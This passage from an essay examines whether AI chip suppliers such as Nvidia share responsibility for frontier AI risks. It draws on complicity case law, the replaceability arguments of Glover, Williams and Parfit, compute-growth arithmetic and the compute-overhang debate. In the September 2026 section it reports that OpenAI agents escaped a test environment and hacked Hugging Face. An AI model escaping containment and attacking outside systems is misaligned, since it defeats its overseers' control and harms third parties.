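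Other statements by the company are vaguer. Nvidia (2024) wrote only that its products were general-purpose platforms "intended for socially beneficial purposes" and that it took "appropriate action" when customers broke its terms of use. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2025), which tracks corporate commitments, found no evidence that Nvidia had publicly supported laws requiring human rights checks.

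Nvidia accepts that misuse is a serious issue for it. An independent firm it hired identified "responsible product use" as one of the five main human rights risks in its business, according to Nvidia's *Sustainability Report Fiscal Year 2025*. The other four were mineral sourcing, working conditions at suppliers, the environment and product development. Nvidia updated its human rights policy the following year in light of these findings.

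### What courts have asked of suppliers

In March 1946 a British military court in Hamburg tried three men from Tesch & Stabenow, a pest-control firm that distributed Zyklon B. The concentration camps used some of this cyanide-based pesticide for its ordinary purpose, killing lice and other vermin, but the SS also used it to murder people in gas chambers. The judge advocate, who advised the court on the law, said it had to be sure of three facts: that the gas had killed Allied nationals, that the firm had supplied it, and that the accused knew its purpose.

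The only serious dispute was over what the men knew. A former bookkeeper testified that he had read a report in which the owner, Bruno Tesch, described proposing the gas as a way to kill people. The court convicted Tesch and his deputy, Karl Weinbacher, and sentenced both to death. It acquitted their technician, Joachim Drosihn, after the judge advocate said there was no evidence that he could have influenced the deliveries. Two years later, American judges at Nuremberg acquitted Wilhelm Mann, an executive at the chemical company IG Farben who had chaired the board supervising another Zyklon B company. The prosecution had not proved that he knew about the killings.

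Although no AI lab resembles the SS, the case is relevant because the product had a legitimate use and the verdicts still depended on what each man knew and could control.

American judges have usually required more than knowledge of a customer's crime to hold a supplier responsible for it. In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), the Supreme Court ruled that people who sold sugar and yeast to illegal distillers did not join a conspiracy merely by knowing what the buyers made. In *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), however, it upheld a drug company's conviction. The company had sold a small-town doctor thousands of morphine tablets a month, more than any honest practice of that size could have needed, and had encouraged bulk orders with discounts. The justices distinguished morphine, a restricted drug, from ordinary goods such as sugar, and treated the size of the orders as evidence of what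 the company knew and intended.

The leading modern case is *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). In 2017, a gunman from the Islamic State group killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub. The family of one victim sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under an American anti-terrorism law, arguing that the companies knew the group was recruiting on their platforms and did too little to stop it. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. It held that aiding and abetting requires conscious and culpable participation in the wrong, whereas the platforms had treated the group like any other user, at arm's length and with indifference. The court did not rule out claims against a supplier that provides routine services in an unusual way or sells something especially dangerous.

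In 2025 the court also rejected Mexico's lawsuit against American gunmakers. Mexico argued that the companies kept supplying dealers while knowing that some sold to traffickers. The court held that this general knowledge was not enough, because Mexico had not identified specific illegal sales that the companies had assisted.

These decisions protect a chipmaker that sells standard products to anyone. They give less protection to one that knows a particular lab's plans, reserves scarce supply for it and pays some of its bills, because the judges in *Taamneh* relied on how distant the platforms' relationship with the terrorists was. Even so, anyone suing the chipmaker for aiding and abetting would first have to show that the lab had committed a legal wrong.

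The law of negligent entrustment may fit reckless labs better. Under this American doctrine, people can be liable for handing something to a person they know, or have reason to know, is likely to use it dangerously. For example, a car rental firm can be liable for giving keys to a visibly drunk customer, even if he intends no harm and the firm shares no purpose with him. Courts disagree about how far the doctrine covers outright sales, and it would be hard to prove that a lab was likely to use hardware dangerously. But the doctrine shows that a supplier can be at fault for a customer's carelessness as well as for a customer's crime.

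The case closest to AI hardware is about surveillance equipment. In 2011, members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China has banned, sued the American networking company Cisco. According to their allegations, which Justice Sonia Sotomayor summarised in her dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe et al* (2026), China wanted a nationwide system to find Falun Gong members online but lacked the engineers to build it. Cisco allegedly competed hard for the work, marketed its services as useful to the crackdown, and had engineers in California design and maintain the system. Officials then allegedly used information from the system to identify, arrest and torture thousands of people. Cisco has denied wrongdoing, and no court has tested these claims at trial, because the appeal was about whether to dismiss the case.

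If the allegations are true, Cisco adapted a product to a purpose it knew to be persecution, which is much more than selling general-purpose equipment to a customer who misused it. Yet on 23 June 2026 the court ordered the claims dismissed. The plaintiffs had relied on the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners bring certain claims in American courts. The justices held, by six votes to three, that only Congress, not judges, may create new rights to sue under it for violations of international law. They also held, by eight to one, that a separate law on torture doesn't cover those who only aid the torturer.

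The majority decided who may create a right to sue, so the ruling gives suppliers little guidance on right and wrong. At the Supreme Court, Cisco did not dispute that international law forbids aiding torture. The majority wrote that Congress, the president or other international actors might still provide redress. But the decision closes an important route to compensation for foreigners harmed abroad with an American company's help. A supplier's own standards therefore matter more, since victims may have no practical way to hold it to any others.

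### The dispute of September and October 2026

In September 2026, Nvidia's own customers were among those warning it about the dangers of their work. *AI labs ask to be slowed, Congress stirs* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that the labs wanted a coordinated slowdown and independent oversight, which they said they could not arrange alone. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for an industry-wide slowdown with shared standards and an international component. More than 1,300 lab employees signed a letter describing intense competitive pressure on each company not to slow down by itself.

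Huang suggested that the alarm about AI-driven cyberattacks also served as a sales pitch. At Dreamforce, a software conference, he said that no new laws were necessary and that companies should move as fast as they could, pausing only if a product became unsafe.

Huang went further in an interview with Ezra Klein, a New York Times podcast host, published on 23 September. They spoke at length about OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) that had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *'Don't ship the product'* (Dina, 2026), Huang saw two engineering problems. OpenAI had failed to isolate the agents properly, and nobody had adequately told them which ways of reaching their goal were off limits. If labs really had no way to contain their experiments, he said, "we have to shut the labs down". He added that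 companies that ship unsafe products face civil and perhaps criminal liability.

Huang rejected the employees' central claim, telling Klein that nobody was pushing the labs to release untested products. He said he had not heard before of chief executives wanting exemptions from competition and product liability rules so that they could slow down. But he agreed with parts of the letter, including its call for outside safety auditors. He estimated that Nvidia puts about 80% of its effort into verification and 20% into design, whereas most labs put 80% into capability, and he expected the labs' balance to reverse. *Nvidia CEO says 'we have to shut the labs down'* (Roach, 2026) reported that Huang did not oppose regulation but considered the current alarm a "distraction".

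Ordinary product law supports Huang's view, since it usually puts the main responsibility on the company that makes and tests the finished product. A lab that thinks its model is unsafe can also keep it off the market. His claim about pressure is less convincing. A lab that stops alone risks losing customers and staff to rivals that carry on, which is why the employees wanted coordination. Nvidia's financing may add to the pressure, because OpenAI will need revenue to pay for a 20-year lease when the Ohio data centres open.

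On 14 October, Bloomberg's Emily Chang asked Huang in London whether he would stop supplying an irresponsible developer. "It's a hypothetical, but yes," he replied, though he would talk to the company first (*Nvidia CEO says he would cut off buyers who build unsafe AI*, The Straits Times, 2026). He said that Nvidia doesn't run other people's companies and will go only so far in judging how they use a general-purpose technology. He thought that the fears were growing pains and that the industry should speed up work on containing and monitoring AI. Nvidia also pledged $250 million worth of computing time over five years to British research on AI safety.

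By answering yes, Huang conceded that a company selling a general-purpose product keeps some responsibility for how it is used. But he gave no test for what counts as unsafe, and he named nobody outside Nvidia who would apply one.

The case isn't entirely hypothetical, because by the time of the Bloomberg interview OpenAI had already failed to contain an experiment, the kind of failure Huang had discussed with Klein. Huang could fairly reply that one escape doesn't prove a lab incapable of containing its systems, and that engineers can fix a faulty test environment. But that is a judgement about a particular customer's safety, and a supplier can't make it without looking at the evidence.

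Nvidia already turns customers away on other grounds. In 2025 it built a list of approved buyers across Singapore, Malaysia and Japan, and more than half of its previous customers in the region lost their clearance under the tighter vetting, according to *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says he would cut off customers* (Dina, 2026). Vetting a buyer's identity is easier than judging a lab's safety practices, but Nvidia can hardly argue that deciding whom to supply is not part of its business.

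### What "general-purpose" excuses

The general-purpose defence is sound for many sales. A university that buys a few servers might use them for climate models, protein research or something harmful, and Nvidia has no practical way to track every program that runs on them. Nobody is to blame for harm they couldn't reasonably have foreseen. The defence also covers the decision to design general-purpose chips, since most of their uses are harmless or good. It is also a reason not to demand constant monitoring, which would intrude on thousands of innocent customers to catch a few wrongdoers.

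The defence that a product is general-purpose depends on the supplier not knowing what the buyer will do with it, and that varies with the sale as well as the product. A rental firm that hands a car to someone it knows is drunk can't excuse itself by saying that cars have many uses. Zyklon B was also used to kill lice, but that did not help its supplier, Bruno Tesch, once the court was satisfied that he knew about the murders. When a lab orders 100,000 chips for its next frontier model and shows the supplier its plans, the supplier can't defend the sale on the grounds that the same chips could have forecast the weather. It may have other defences, such as that the model will be safe or that its benefits justify the risk, but it has to argue for them.

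The buyers' own warnings weaken the defence further, though they are hard to interpret. Huang's suspicion that some of the alarm is marketing has some basis, since a lab that calls its model dangerous is also calling it powerful, and strict rules may hurt smaller rivals more than the market leader. But a slowdown would cost the labs sales, and many of the 1,300 employees had pay and careers at stake. Vague warnings from a company's leaders deserve some scepticism, but a documented escape from a test environment deserves much less because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives.

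The labs also didn't say that they intended to do wrong. They were more like drivers who complain that all the traffic is going too fast and offer to slow down if the others do. Their warning doesn't oblige a supplier to refuse to serve them. Punishing a lab for speaking up would teach the rest to keep quiet, and an isolated refusal might achieve little. But after the warning, the supplier can no longer say it had no reason to consider the danger.

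A supplier in Nvidia's position would therefore owe more to the public after September 2026 than before, even if it remained doubtful about the risk. At a minimum, it should ask the labs it finances what evidence they have for their warnings and what would make them stop a training run. It should also decide before the next large order what would lead it to refuse one. Huang estimates that most labs put 80% of their effort into capability, which implies that he thinks his customers test too little and gives Nvidia a reason to ask. Because he already supports outside auditors, Nvidia could rely on their findings rather than be the sole judge of labs in which it owns shares.

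Companies further from the labs, such as memory makers and cable suppliers, have much less responsibility. They should respond to clear evidence of abuse if it reaches them, but nobody could reasonably expect them to investigate every lab that ends up using their products.

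## Would the chips be made anyway?

A chip founder can answer most charges of complicity by saying that if their company didn't make these chips, somebody else would. This is the replaceability argument. The EA Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do good effectively, illustrates it with an example from 80,000 Hours. If a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations had turned the job down, another surgeon would probably have taken it and saved most of the same people, so her counterfactual impact is much smaller than 100 lives.

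Benjamin Todd pointed out in *Which ethical careers make a difference?* (2012) that the person who takes a job someone else turns down would otherwise have done something else, so one decision sets off a chain of replacements. A chip start-up that never opens leaves wafers, memory and engineers for other companies, and only some of those companies make AI chips. The argument that someone else would do the work is also easy to abuse. 80,000 Hours warned in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) that people who use it to claim that their impact is small need a much more detailed analysis than people usually offer.

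The founder is making two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that the world will have roughly as much compute with the venture as without it. The second is that a company that adds nothing to the total has done nothing wrong.

### What limits the supply of AI chips

A new AI chip adds to total compute only if its maker can build it without taking scarce parts from other AI chips. That has been difficult lately. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest American chip designers used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory, by value, in 2025. Their spending on chip components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for about two-thirds of the increase.

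The memory market also provides an example of a large buyer dropping out. Chinese companies bought a lot of high-bandwidth memory in 2024, including an estimated 7 million stacks from Samsung in December alone, before new American export controls closed off most of that trade. By the second half of 2025, according to Epoch AI, the four American designers were using nearly all of the world's supply. Their demand was rising quickly anyway, so the episode doesn't prove that they would replace any buyer who left. But it is what we would expect for a product in short supply if the replaceability argument is right.

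TSMC's most advanced manufacturing processes, 3nm and 2nm, were also still in short supply in September 2026, as was its chip packaging, CoWoS. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported that TSMC was adjusting how it divided this capacity among customers, and that Amazon's chip-design unit had obtained more of the 3nm supply. Morgan Stanley expected AMD's share of packaging to rise in 2027 and Nvidia's to fall, according to *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* (Yang, 2026). A smaller share need not mean fewer chips for Nvidia, because TSMC's packaging output will reportedly reach at least 200,000 wafers a month in 2027, nearly three times the level at the end of 2025 (Chen, 2026, *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*).

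Packaging may therefore be the first of these shortages to ease. *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3*, from the newsletter techsoda, cites a projection that the gap between supply and demand would shrink from about 20% early in 2026 to about 10% by the end of the year, leaving memory as the main limit. Wafers could become harder to get, because Nvidia's new Rubin chips use the 3nm process and AI will need a larger share of it. TSMC told shareholders in June that it would probably fall short of demand for years. Rißka writes in *TSMC, Samsung und Intel* that Samsung and Intel can't fill the gap, because Samsung missed the chance to expand and Intel postponed its expansion.

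Chips also compete for electricity and money. AI computing draws tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York state uses. In June 2026, the five largest cloud and internet companies were on course to spend more on capital investment than their operations brought in, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. A customer with a fixed budget or a fixed power connection must choose between competing companies' chips.

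### When a new chip adds to the total

Suppose memory is the only limit and a start-up obtains some of it. The compute it adds is

net addition = compute from the new chips − compute that other designers would have got from the same memory

If the new chip does the same work per gigabyte of memory as rival chips, it adds nothing to the world's total compute, however many the start-up sells. If it does 43% more, memory that would have provided 3.5% of the world's new compute provides 5% instead. Of that 5%, 3.5% replaces compute that rival chips would have provided, and 1.5% is additional. The same calculation works for wafers or power when those are scarce.

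A chip can add more to the world's AI compute if it doesn't need high-bandwidth memory, the scarcest part. Cerebras makes a processor the size of a whole wafer and keeps its working memory on the silicon, so it avoids that shortage. It still needs TSMC's wafers. If it outbids a phone maker for them, the world gets more AI compute and fewer phones. The gain is smaller if it outbids Nvidia, which would also have used the wafers for AI chips.

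New factories add supply more directly, though they take years to build and need ASML's EUV machines, which are scarce. If a factory gets a machine that another chipmaker would have used for AI chips, it adds less to the total supply than it produces. The largest additions come from companies that relieve the tightest bottleneck in the supply chain, such as a memory maker that opens a production line or ASML when it builds an extra machine. An interconnect company can add useful compute by keeping existing chips busier.

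A founder can't be sure which part will be scarce. The main limit moved from packaging to memory within about a year, and a new chip usually takes longer than that to design. Displacement also changes over time. A start-up that bids for sold-out memory raises the price of memory, which encourages memory makers to expand, so rivals eventually regain some of the supply they lost. If the shortage ended, customers would be harder to get than parts, and the start-up would displace rivals by winning their sales.

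### The rebound effect

Some chip companies say their products will let customers do the same work with less hardware and electricity. Customers often respond by doing more work, which economists call the rebound effect. The economist William Stanley Jevons described it in *The Coal Question* (1865), where he argued that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal because people found so many new uses for cheaper steam power.

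The size of the rebound in demand depends on how strongly customers respond to price. Suppose a new chip halves the cost and the electricity of each answer from an AI model. If customers then ask for 50% more answers, total electricity use falls by a quarter. If they ask for three times as many, it rises by half. During a shortage some rebound is almost automatic, because other customers are waiting for any chips that one customer no longer needs.

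Recent history fits a strong rebound. Epoch AI has found that the cost of running models at a fixed level of performance falls enormously each year, yet companies keep buying far more compute. Lower prices don't explain all of that growth, since the models also became more useful. Still, a founder who promises that an efficient chip will reduce total compute use would need unusually good evidence. An efficient inference chip can even increase training, if a lab moves its chatbot onto the new chips and gives the old ones to its researchers.

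### Nineteen days or six

With the supply of new compute growing 2.5-fold a year, a venture that permanently adds a fraction *a* to it makes every later level of supply arrive earlier by

time gained = ln(1 + *a*) / ln(2.5) years

Adding 5% gives 0.0488 / 0.916 = 0.053 years, or about 19 days. If 70% of the venture's output only displaces rivals' output, the net addition is 1.5% and the gain is about 6 days.

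| Change in supply | Net addition | Supply arrives earlier by |
|---|---|---|
| A start-up adds 0.1% and displaces nobody | 0.1% | About 10 hours |
| A venture provides 5%, of which 70% displaces rivals | 1.5% | About 6 days |
| A venture provides 5% and displaces nobody | 5% | About 19 days |
| A breakthrough lets every new chip do 30% more work | 30% | About 105 days |

These numbers are small because supply is growing fast. If it grew only 1.5-fold a year, the 5% addition would gain 44 days instead of 19. Even if Nvidia's 60% share of compute had never existed and nobody had replaced any of it, supply would be only about a year behind by this calculation. That probably understates Nvidia's importance, because growth itself might have been slower without the company.

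The formula assumes that the addition continues. A single batch of chips matters less over time because later generations are much larger. The formula also describes new sales, as Epoch AI's growth figure does, and the stock of installed chips responds more slowly. With steady 2.5-fold annual growth, the latest year's sales make up 60% of all the compute ever sold. After one year of 5% additions, the stock is therefore only 3% larger, which puts it about 12 days ahead of where it would otherwise have been.

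A breakthrough that spreads across the industry changes the figure much more, because it multiplies everyone's output instead of one company's. A start-up with tiny sales could bring supply forward by months if every large designer licensed or copied its idea. If the idea also made later improvements easier, so that annual growth rose from 2.5-fold to 2.6-fold, the industry would gain roughly another 16 days for each year the faster growth continued. But ideas are replaceable too, and if a rival would have found the same method two years later, most of the gain would fall within those two years.

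### Why earlier chips are not the same as earlier capability

Getting chips six days sooner doesn't mean getting more capable AI six days sooner, because capability also depends on algorithms and data. The largest training runs have also grown faster than the supply of chips, with their compute increasing fivefold each year. At that rate, 1.5% more compute would let them reach any given size only about three days earlier.

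The effect could also be larger, depending on who gets the chips. Adding 1.5% to all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would have meant about 300,000 more H100-equivalents. If OpenAI had received all of them, its compute would have risen by about 18%, or about six weeks of growth at the rate its compute was then growing. A lab might also use extra chips for experiments that lead to a better algorithm, which could improve capability far more than the extra hardware alone would.

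If rivals would have made some of a venture's chips anyway, the venture is responsible for less of the benefit from those chips as well as less of the harm. A founder who tells critics that rivals would have supplied 70% of the chips can't then claim full credit for the medicines that customers discover with them. Whether making compute available earlier is harmful is a separate question.

### Glover: what if it really makes no difference?

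The moral claim is that a company does nothing wrong if somebody else would have done the same. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this claim in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), using the example of a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody did this research, but says, correctly, that another scientist would take the job. Glover's first worry is that the same defence would excuse hired killers and torturers, since somebody else can always be found to do their work.

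Glover distinguishes acts that make no difference from acts that only seem to make none. In his example, 100 armed bandits raid a village where 100 people are eating lunch, and each bandit takes one person's meal. The bandits later feel guilty and change their method. Each lunch consists of 100 beans, and each bandit now takes one bean from every plate. Nobody can notice the loss of a single bean, so every bandit believes he has harmed no one, although the villagers are as hungry as before. Glover concludes that where harm is a matter of degree, each person is responsible for a fraction of it, so if 100 acts together cause a noticeable harm, each counts as a hundredth of that harm.

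This principle doesn't apply where there is a sharp threshold. An extra vote for a candidate who is already winning by thousands doesn't change who wins. A founder therefore needs to know which kind of harm AI might cause. If the danger grows steadily with compute, a company that adds 1.5% more compute can't treat its contribution as zero. If disaster strikes only when somebody trains a model above a certain size, only the few additions that push a model past that size make a difference. Nobody knows where such a threshold would be, so the founder has to think in terms of probabilities.

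Glover argues that a person's decision usually has side effects even when someone else is certain to take their place. A scientist who refuses weapons work can do more useful research instead, and can campaign against such work without looking like a hypocrite. Refusing also makes the work slightly less respectable. Some of these effects reinforce themselves, as in a run on a currency, where each sale makes other holders more likely to sell. Chip start-ups could have a similar effect in the other direction if each well-funded launch persuades more investors and engineers to join the field.

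Glover accepts that if an act makes things no worse once all its side effects are counted, its consequences give no reason against it. He is unimpressed by people who avoid taking part in harm when their refusal leaves others worse off. A founder could therefore use his argument as a defence, but only after counting the side effects. The defence is stronger for an engineer who fills an existing vacancy than for a founder, who creates a company that might never have existed and recruits talented people who could have worked on something else.

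### Williams: George the chemist

Bernard Williams, another British philosopher, thought this reasoning leaves out something important. *Bernard Williams, “Against Utilitarianism”*, from the University of Notre Dame's God and the Good Life, reproduces his 1973 example. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, and the family's money troubles are hurting his small children. An older chemist offers to get him a well-paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George opposes such research, but the older chemist tells him that if he refuses, the job will go to someone without his scruples, who would pursue the research more eagerly.

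If only consequences matter, George should take the job, because his family would benefit and the weapons would probably arrive later. Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021) summarises Williams's two objections to this reasoning. The first is that it makes George as responsible for what other people do as for what he does himself. The second is that it threatens his integrity, because it requires him to set aside a commitment that makes him who he is whenever other people's plans make that convenient.

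Glover replied that people don't lose their integrity when they decide that a strong feeling is mistaken. Someone revolted by animal experiments might consider what medicine gains from them and conclude that the revulsion was exaggerated. It is also hard to tell which feelings deserve moral weight, since an atheist raised in the church may still feel guilty about staying in bed on Sunday. And if George refuses only to protect his own sense of purity, he puts it ahead of the people his more eager replacement will harm.

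For a chip founder, Williams's argument is mainly a defence of refusing to build hardware for frontier AI. Someone who believes that frontier AI endangers the world may refuse even if refusing changes nothing. The argument is no reason to condemn a founder who thinks frontier AI is good, because that founder betrays no commitment by building the hardware.

The argument that the chips would be made anyway is most awkward for founders who fear frontier AI but enter the business because a less careful company would otherwise take their place. The older chemist gave George a similar reason. But George could do some good by secretly working slowly, whereas a chip company that works slowly loses its customers. Glover also doubted that anyone could keep up such a deception for long without damaging the rest of their character. A careful founder therefore needs to plan what the company will do differently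 from the rival it displaces and consider whether it could keep doing so under pressure from investors.

### Parfit: small parts in large harms

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit accepts part of the replaceability argument. Suppose I can save either one person's life or another person's arm, and I know that somebody else will save the life if I don't. Parfit says I should save the arm, because that would make a difference. But he denies that people may always judge each of their acts separately. If two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him, each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. Parfit thinks both act wrongly because together they kill him.

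Parfit made the same point about harms too small to notice. In his example, a thousand torturers each press a button that very slightly increases the pain of a thousand victims. No victim can feel the effect of any one button, but together the torturers cause agony. On this view, suppliers who together make a disaster possible can't each escape blame by pointing to the others. But the torturers do nothing but harm, whereas chipmakers also help to produce medicines and useful software. Parfit's argument therefore applies to chipmakers only if what they do together is wrong on balance.

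Parfit also warned against ignoring tiny probabilities when the stakes are enormous. A one-in-a-million chance of killing one person may not be worth worrying about, but a nuclear engineer should worry about the same chance of killing a million people. If a founder brings supply forward by six days and this raises the chance of a catastrophe that would kill a billion people by one in a million, the expected number of deaths rises by a thousand, which the founder can't dismiss as negligible. The same reasoning applies to tiny chances of enormous benefits.

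Four years later, Parfit changed his mind about groups. In *What We Together Do* (1988), a rough draft, he wrote that "the mistake was mine" and that single acts could explain all these cases. Each gunman acts wrongly if he has reason to think his own shot will shorten the victim's life, or if he encourages the other to shoot by agreeing to a joint plan. If they have no agreement but each is certain the other will fire, the case against each is weaker and depends more on his motives.

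Under this later view, a founder who merely assumes that rivals would fill the gap completely has a weaker defense than one who has good evidence for it. Parfit added that each person should hold back if doing so can do no harm and there is the slightest chance that enough others will hold back too.

A chip company that holds back alone usually gives up whatever good its chips would have done, and it may lose customers to a more reckless company. Parfit treats such cases as coordination problems, in which the right choice depends on what the others are likely to do. He had argued earlier, in *Reasons and Persons*, that people in this position should also ask whether they could persuade the group to act differently. So a founder who thinks the industry is moving too fast, but that leaving would achieve nothing, has a reason to propose limits on every supplier and publicly commit to accepting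 them, even while the company keeps selling.

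## Does more computing power make advanced AI more dangerous?

Extra computing power might make advanced AI arrive sooner, which would leave less time to prepare for it. It might also affect how fast AI improves after that, but people who worry about AI disagree about whether improvement would be faster or slower. In 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, argued that building advanced AI early would be safer because it would then improve more gradually. Critics thought his later plans to make chips undermined this argument.

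### Arriving sooner and improving faster

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which Altman wrote in February 2023, describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans". Takeoff is the field's term for the period in which AI goes from roughly that level to far beyond it. A slow takeoff might last years, a fast one months or less. Altman preferred a slow one because it would give people time to solve safety problems and adapt, and most of his critics agree with him.

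Tom Davidson, a researcher who models AI progress, starts the clock a little earlier. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, takeoff begins when AI could easily do a fifth of cognitive work, measured by economic value, and ends when it could do all of it. His best guess was that AGI would need 10,000 times as much effective compute to train as the weaker AI. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so more chips and better algorithms both help to close the gap. If training compute grows by a factor *c* each year and algorithmic efficiency by a factor *a*, closing it takes

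years = ln(10,000) / ln(*c* × *a*)

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of about 3 for *a*. The table shows what this estimate implies at different rates of hardware growth.

| Growth in training compute | Time to close the gap |
|---|---|
| None | 8.4 years |
| 2.5-fold a year, like the supply of new chips | 4.6 years |
| 5-fold a year, like recent frontier training runs | 3.4 years |

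These figures are rough, because nobody knows how big the gap is and algorithms would probably improve more slowly without new chips to test them on. Davidson's own model also counts the work that AI systems do before AGI, which would shorten the takeoff in every row. But in this simpler calculation, the speed of takeoff depends on how fast compute is growing, while the amount of compute mostly affects when takeoff begins. A start-up that adds a few per cent to the supply of compute makes takeoff begin days earlier but barely changes its speed. An invention that lets the whole industry grow faster makes takeoff begin earlier and also speeds it up.

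### What a two-year pause would store up

A compute overhang could make progress more sudden. Suppose labs stopped training frontier models for two years while chipmakers kept increasing supply 2.5-fold a year. Annual compute sales and the stock of installed chips would both grow 6.25-fold over that time. A lab with an unchanged share of that stock could then begin a training run about six times as large as its last one. Frontier training compute normally grows fivefold a year, so this single step would equal almost 14 months of normal growth.

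If chip output also stopped growing during the pause, yearly supply would be no higher afterward than before, so the sixfold jump would be impossible. Labs would still have more chips after the pause than before it, because two more years of flat sales would make the installed stock about 2.2 times as large, ignoring chips that wear out.

The simple formula above gives a rough estimate of the effect. If supply kept growing 2.5-fold a year and algorithms did not improve, a two-year pause at the start of the gap would delay AGI by about 13 months, because the chips stockpiled during the pause would make up the other 11. Closing the gap would take 3.7 years after the restart instead of 4.6. If researchers also kept improving algorithms at full speed during the pause, labs could return to the old trend almost at once, through a 56-fold leap in effective compute. People would have gained two years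 to study weaker systems, but would then face a much stronger one with little in between. Labs could avoid the leap by agreeing to resume in stages, although they would be under pressure to break such an agreement.

One commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond* defines an overhang differently, as any situation in which somebody might find an algorithm for transformative AI before labs have scaled up as far as existing hardware allows. By that definition, an overhang can exist without any pause. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so a lab that suddenly got much more money could increase its compute several times over without waiting for new chips.

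AI made a leap of this kind in 2012, when three researchers at the University of Toronto trained AlexNet, an image-recognition network, on two ordinary gaming cards. Its error rate in a leading competition was about 15%, against 26% for the runner-up. The cards had been on sale for almost two years, but a good way to use them had been missing. When AI is waiting for better hardware, it can improve only as fast as chips do, whereas a new idea can take effect quickly on every suitable chip that already exists. The more chips there are, the more likely it is that the last thing missing will be an idea.

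### Altman's argument and his chip plan

Altman wrote in a 2023 essay that a shorter time until AGI seemed better for coordination and more likely to lead to a slow takeoff "due to less of a compute overhang". A LessWrong commenter explained that if the world delayed work on AGI for ten years, chips would improve so much that AGI might run on a small cluster or even a laptop. By this reasoning, it would be safer to build AGI while it still took an enormous and conspicuous amount of hardware.

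Hadshar and Lintz made a fuller case in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*. They thought the overhang was plausibly lower than it would be later, when new computing technology or an influx of capital might suddenly expand supply, and that a moratorium on large training runs would directly add to it. They also valued time during takeoff more than time before it, because the relevant systems would exist by then and people could work with them. But they accepted that their argument would fail if a longer wait for AGI made the world safer than a slower takeoff would.

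In February 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that Sam Altman was talking to the United Arab Emirates and other investors about raising up to $7 trillion to make AI chips. That was 13 times the world's chip sales in 2023, according to Daniel (2024) in *Sam Altman’s $7 trillion AI chip dream has him rounding on critics*. Altman expected a shortage of AI chips and the factories to make them, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman and Elon Musk are playing a game of one-upmanship* (2024). In March, he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he had never said he was raising $7 trillion, but that the world should invest heavily in making more compute.

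In Obsolete's *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy*, the journalist Garrison Lovely accused Altman of contradicting himself. Lovely argued that if a shortage of compute would keep takeoff slow, a plan to end the shortage would speed it up. Cheaper compute, he wrote, "speeds things up without any necessary increase in understanding". He didn't expect Altman to raise the money for the plan, but he calculated that even 1% of it would nearly double the world's annual spending on chipmaking equipment.

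Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, went further and argued that a company can't try to multiply investment in hardware and also claim that it has to hurry because of an overhang. In his view, the plan left OpenAI's strategy with no justification.

Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Sam Altman wants $7 trillion* explained why some people had trusted the 2023 argument. If labs always build the best AI that existing chips allow, AI can improve no faster than the chip supply, which naturally grows slowly. A giant leap in supply would remove that protection. Alexander concluded that OpenAI was genuinely interested in safety, but only as far as it was compatible with scaling up as fast as possible.

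Some of Lovely's readers thought abundant hardware would make progress more gradual. One argued that in a slow takeoff, companies spend trillions on hardware and weaker AI before anyone builds AGI. By then, AI systems would already be trading, defending computers and doing research, so the first AGI would have fewer easy ways to gain power.

Another reader, who worked on AI chips, imagined that people ignored AI for 20 more years while ordinary chips kept improving. Computing power would become about 256 times cheaper, so an amount that costs $7 trillion today would cost $27 billion, and whoever found the right method could make a huge leap. If chips instead go straight into AI data centres, developers see the results as they scale up and may discover dangers while their systems are still weak. This reader also thought that today's AI chips were too specialised to run a very different kind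 of AI.

Other readers answered that this compared the plan with the wrong alternative. The choice was between OpenAI with a vast chip programme and OpenAI without one, and nobody was proposing to ignore AI for 20 years. Factories can also switch to other kinds of chips if those become more profitable. One reader imagined a century of technical progress happening overnight. AGI might then arrive tomorrow and the takeoff would last a day, so speeding everything up can't be a reliable way to get a slow takeoff.

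Lovely and Mowshowitz were right that Altman's plan to make more chips didn't fit his argument. His essay treated hardware growth as something that happens anyway and that AI developers should keep up with, which justifies using existing chips promptly but not making new ones sooner. The critics were less precise about the overhang, because new chips don't add to unused computing power if labs use them as soon as they arrive. Their better complaint was that the chip supply limited the speed of AI progress and Altman wanted to raise that limit.

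OpenAI has since made plans on a similar scale. In January 2025 it announced Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre programme, with SoftBank and other partners. That October it agreed with Broadcom to deploy ten gigawatts of chips of its own design, on top of the six gigawatts it was ordering from AMD. In November Altman said the company had committed about $1.4 trillion over eight years. Most of this money is for chips and data centres, not new factories, so part of it buys supply that others would have used.

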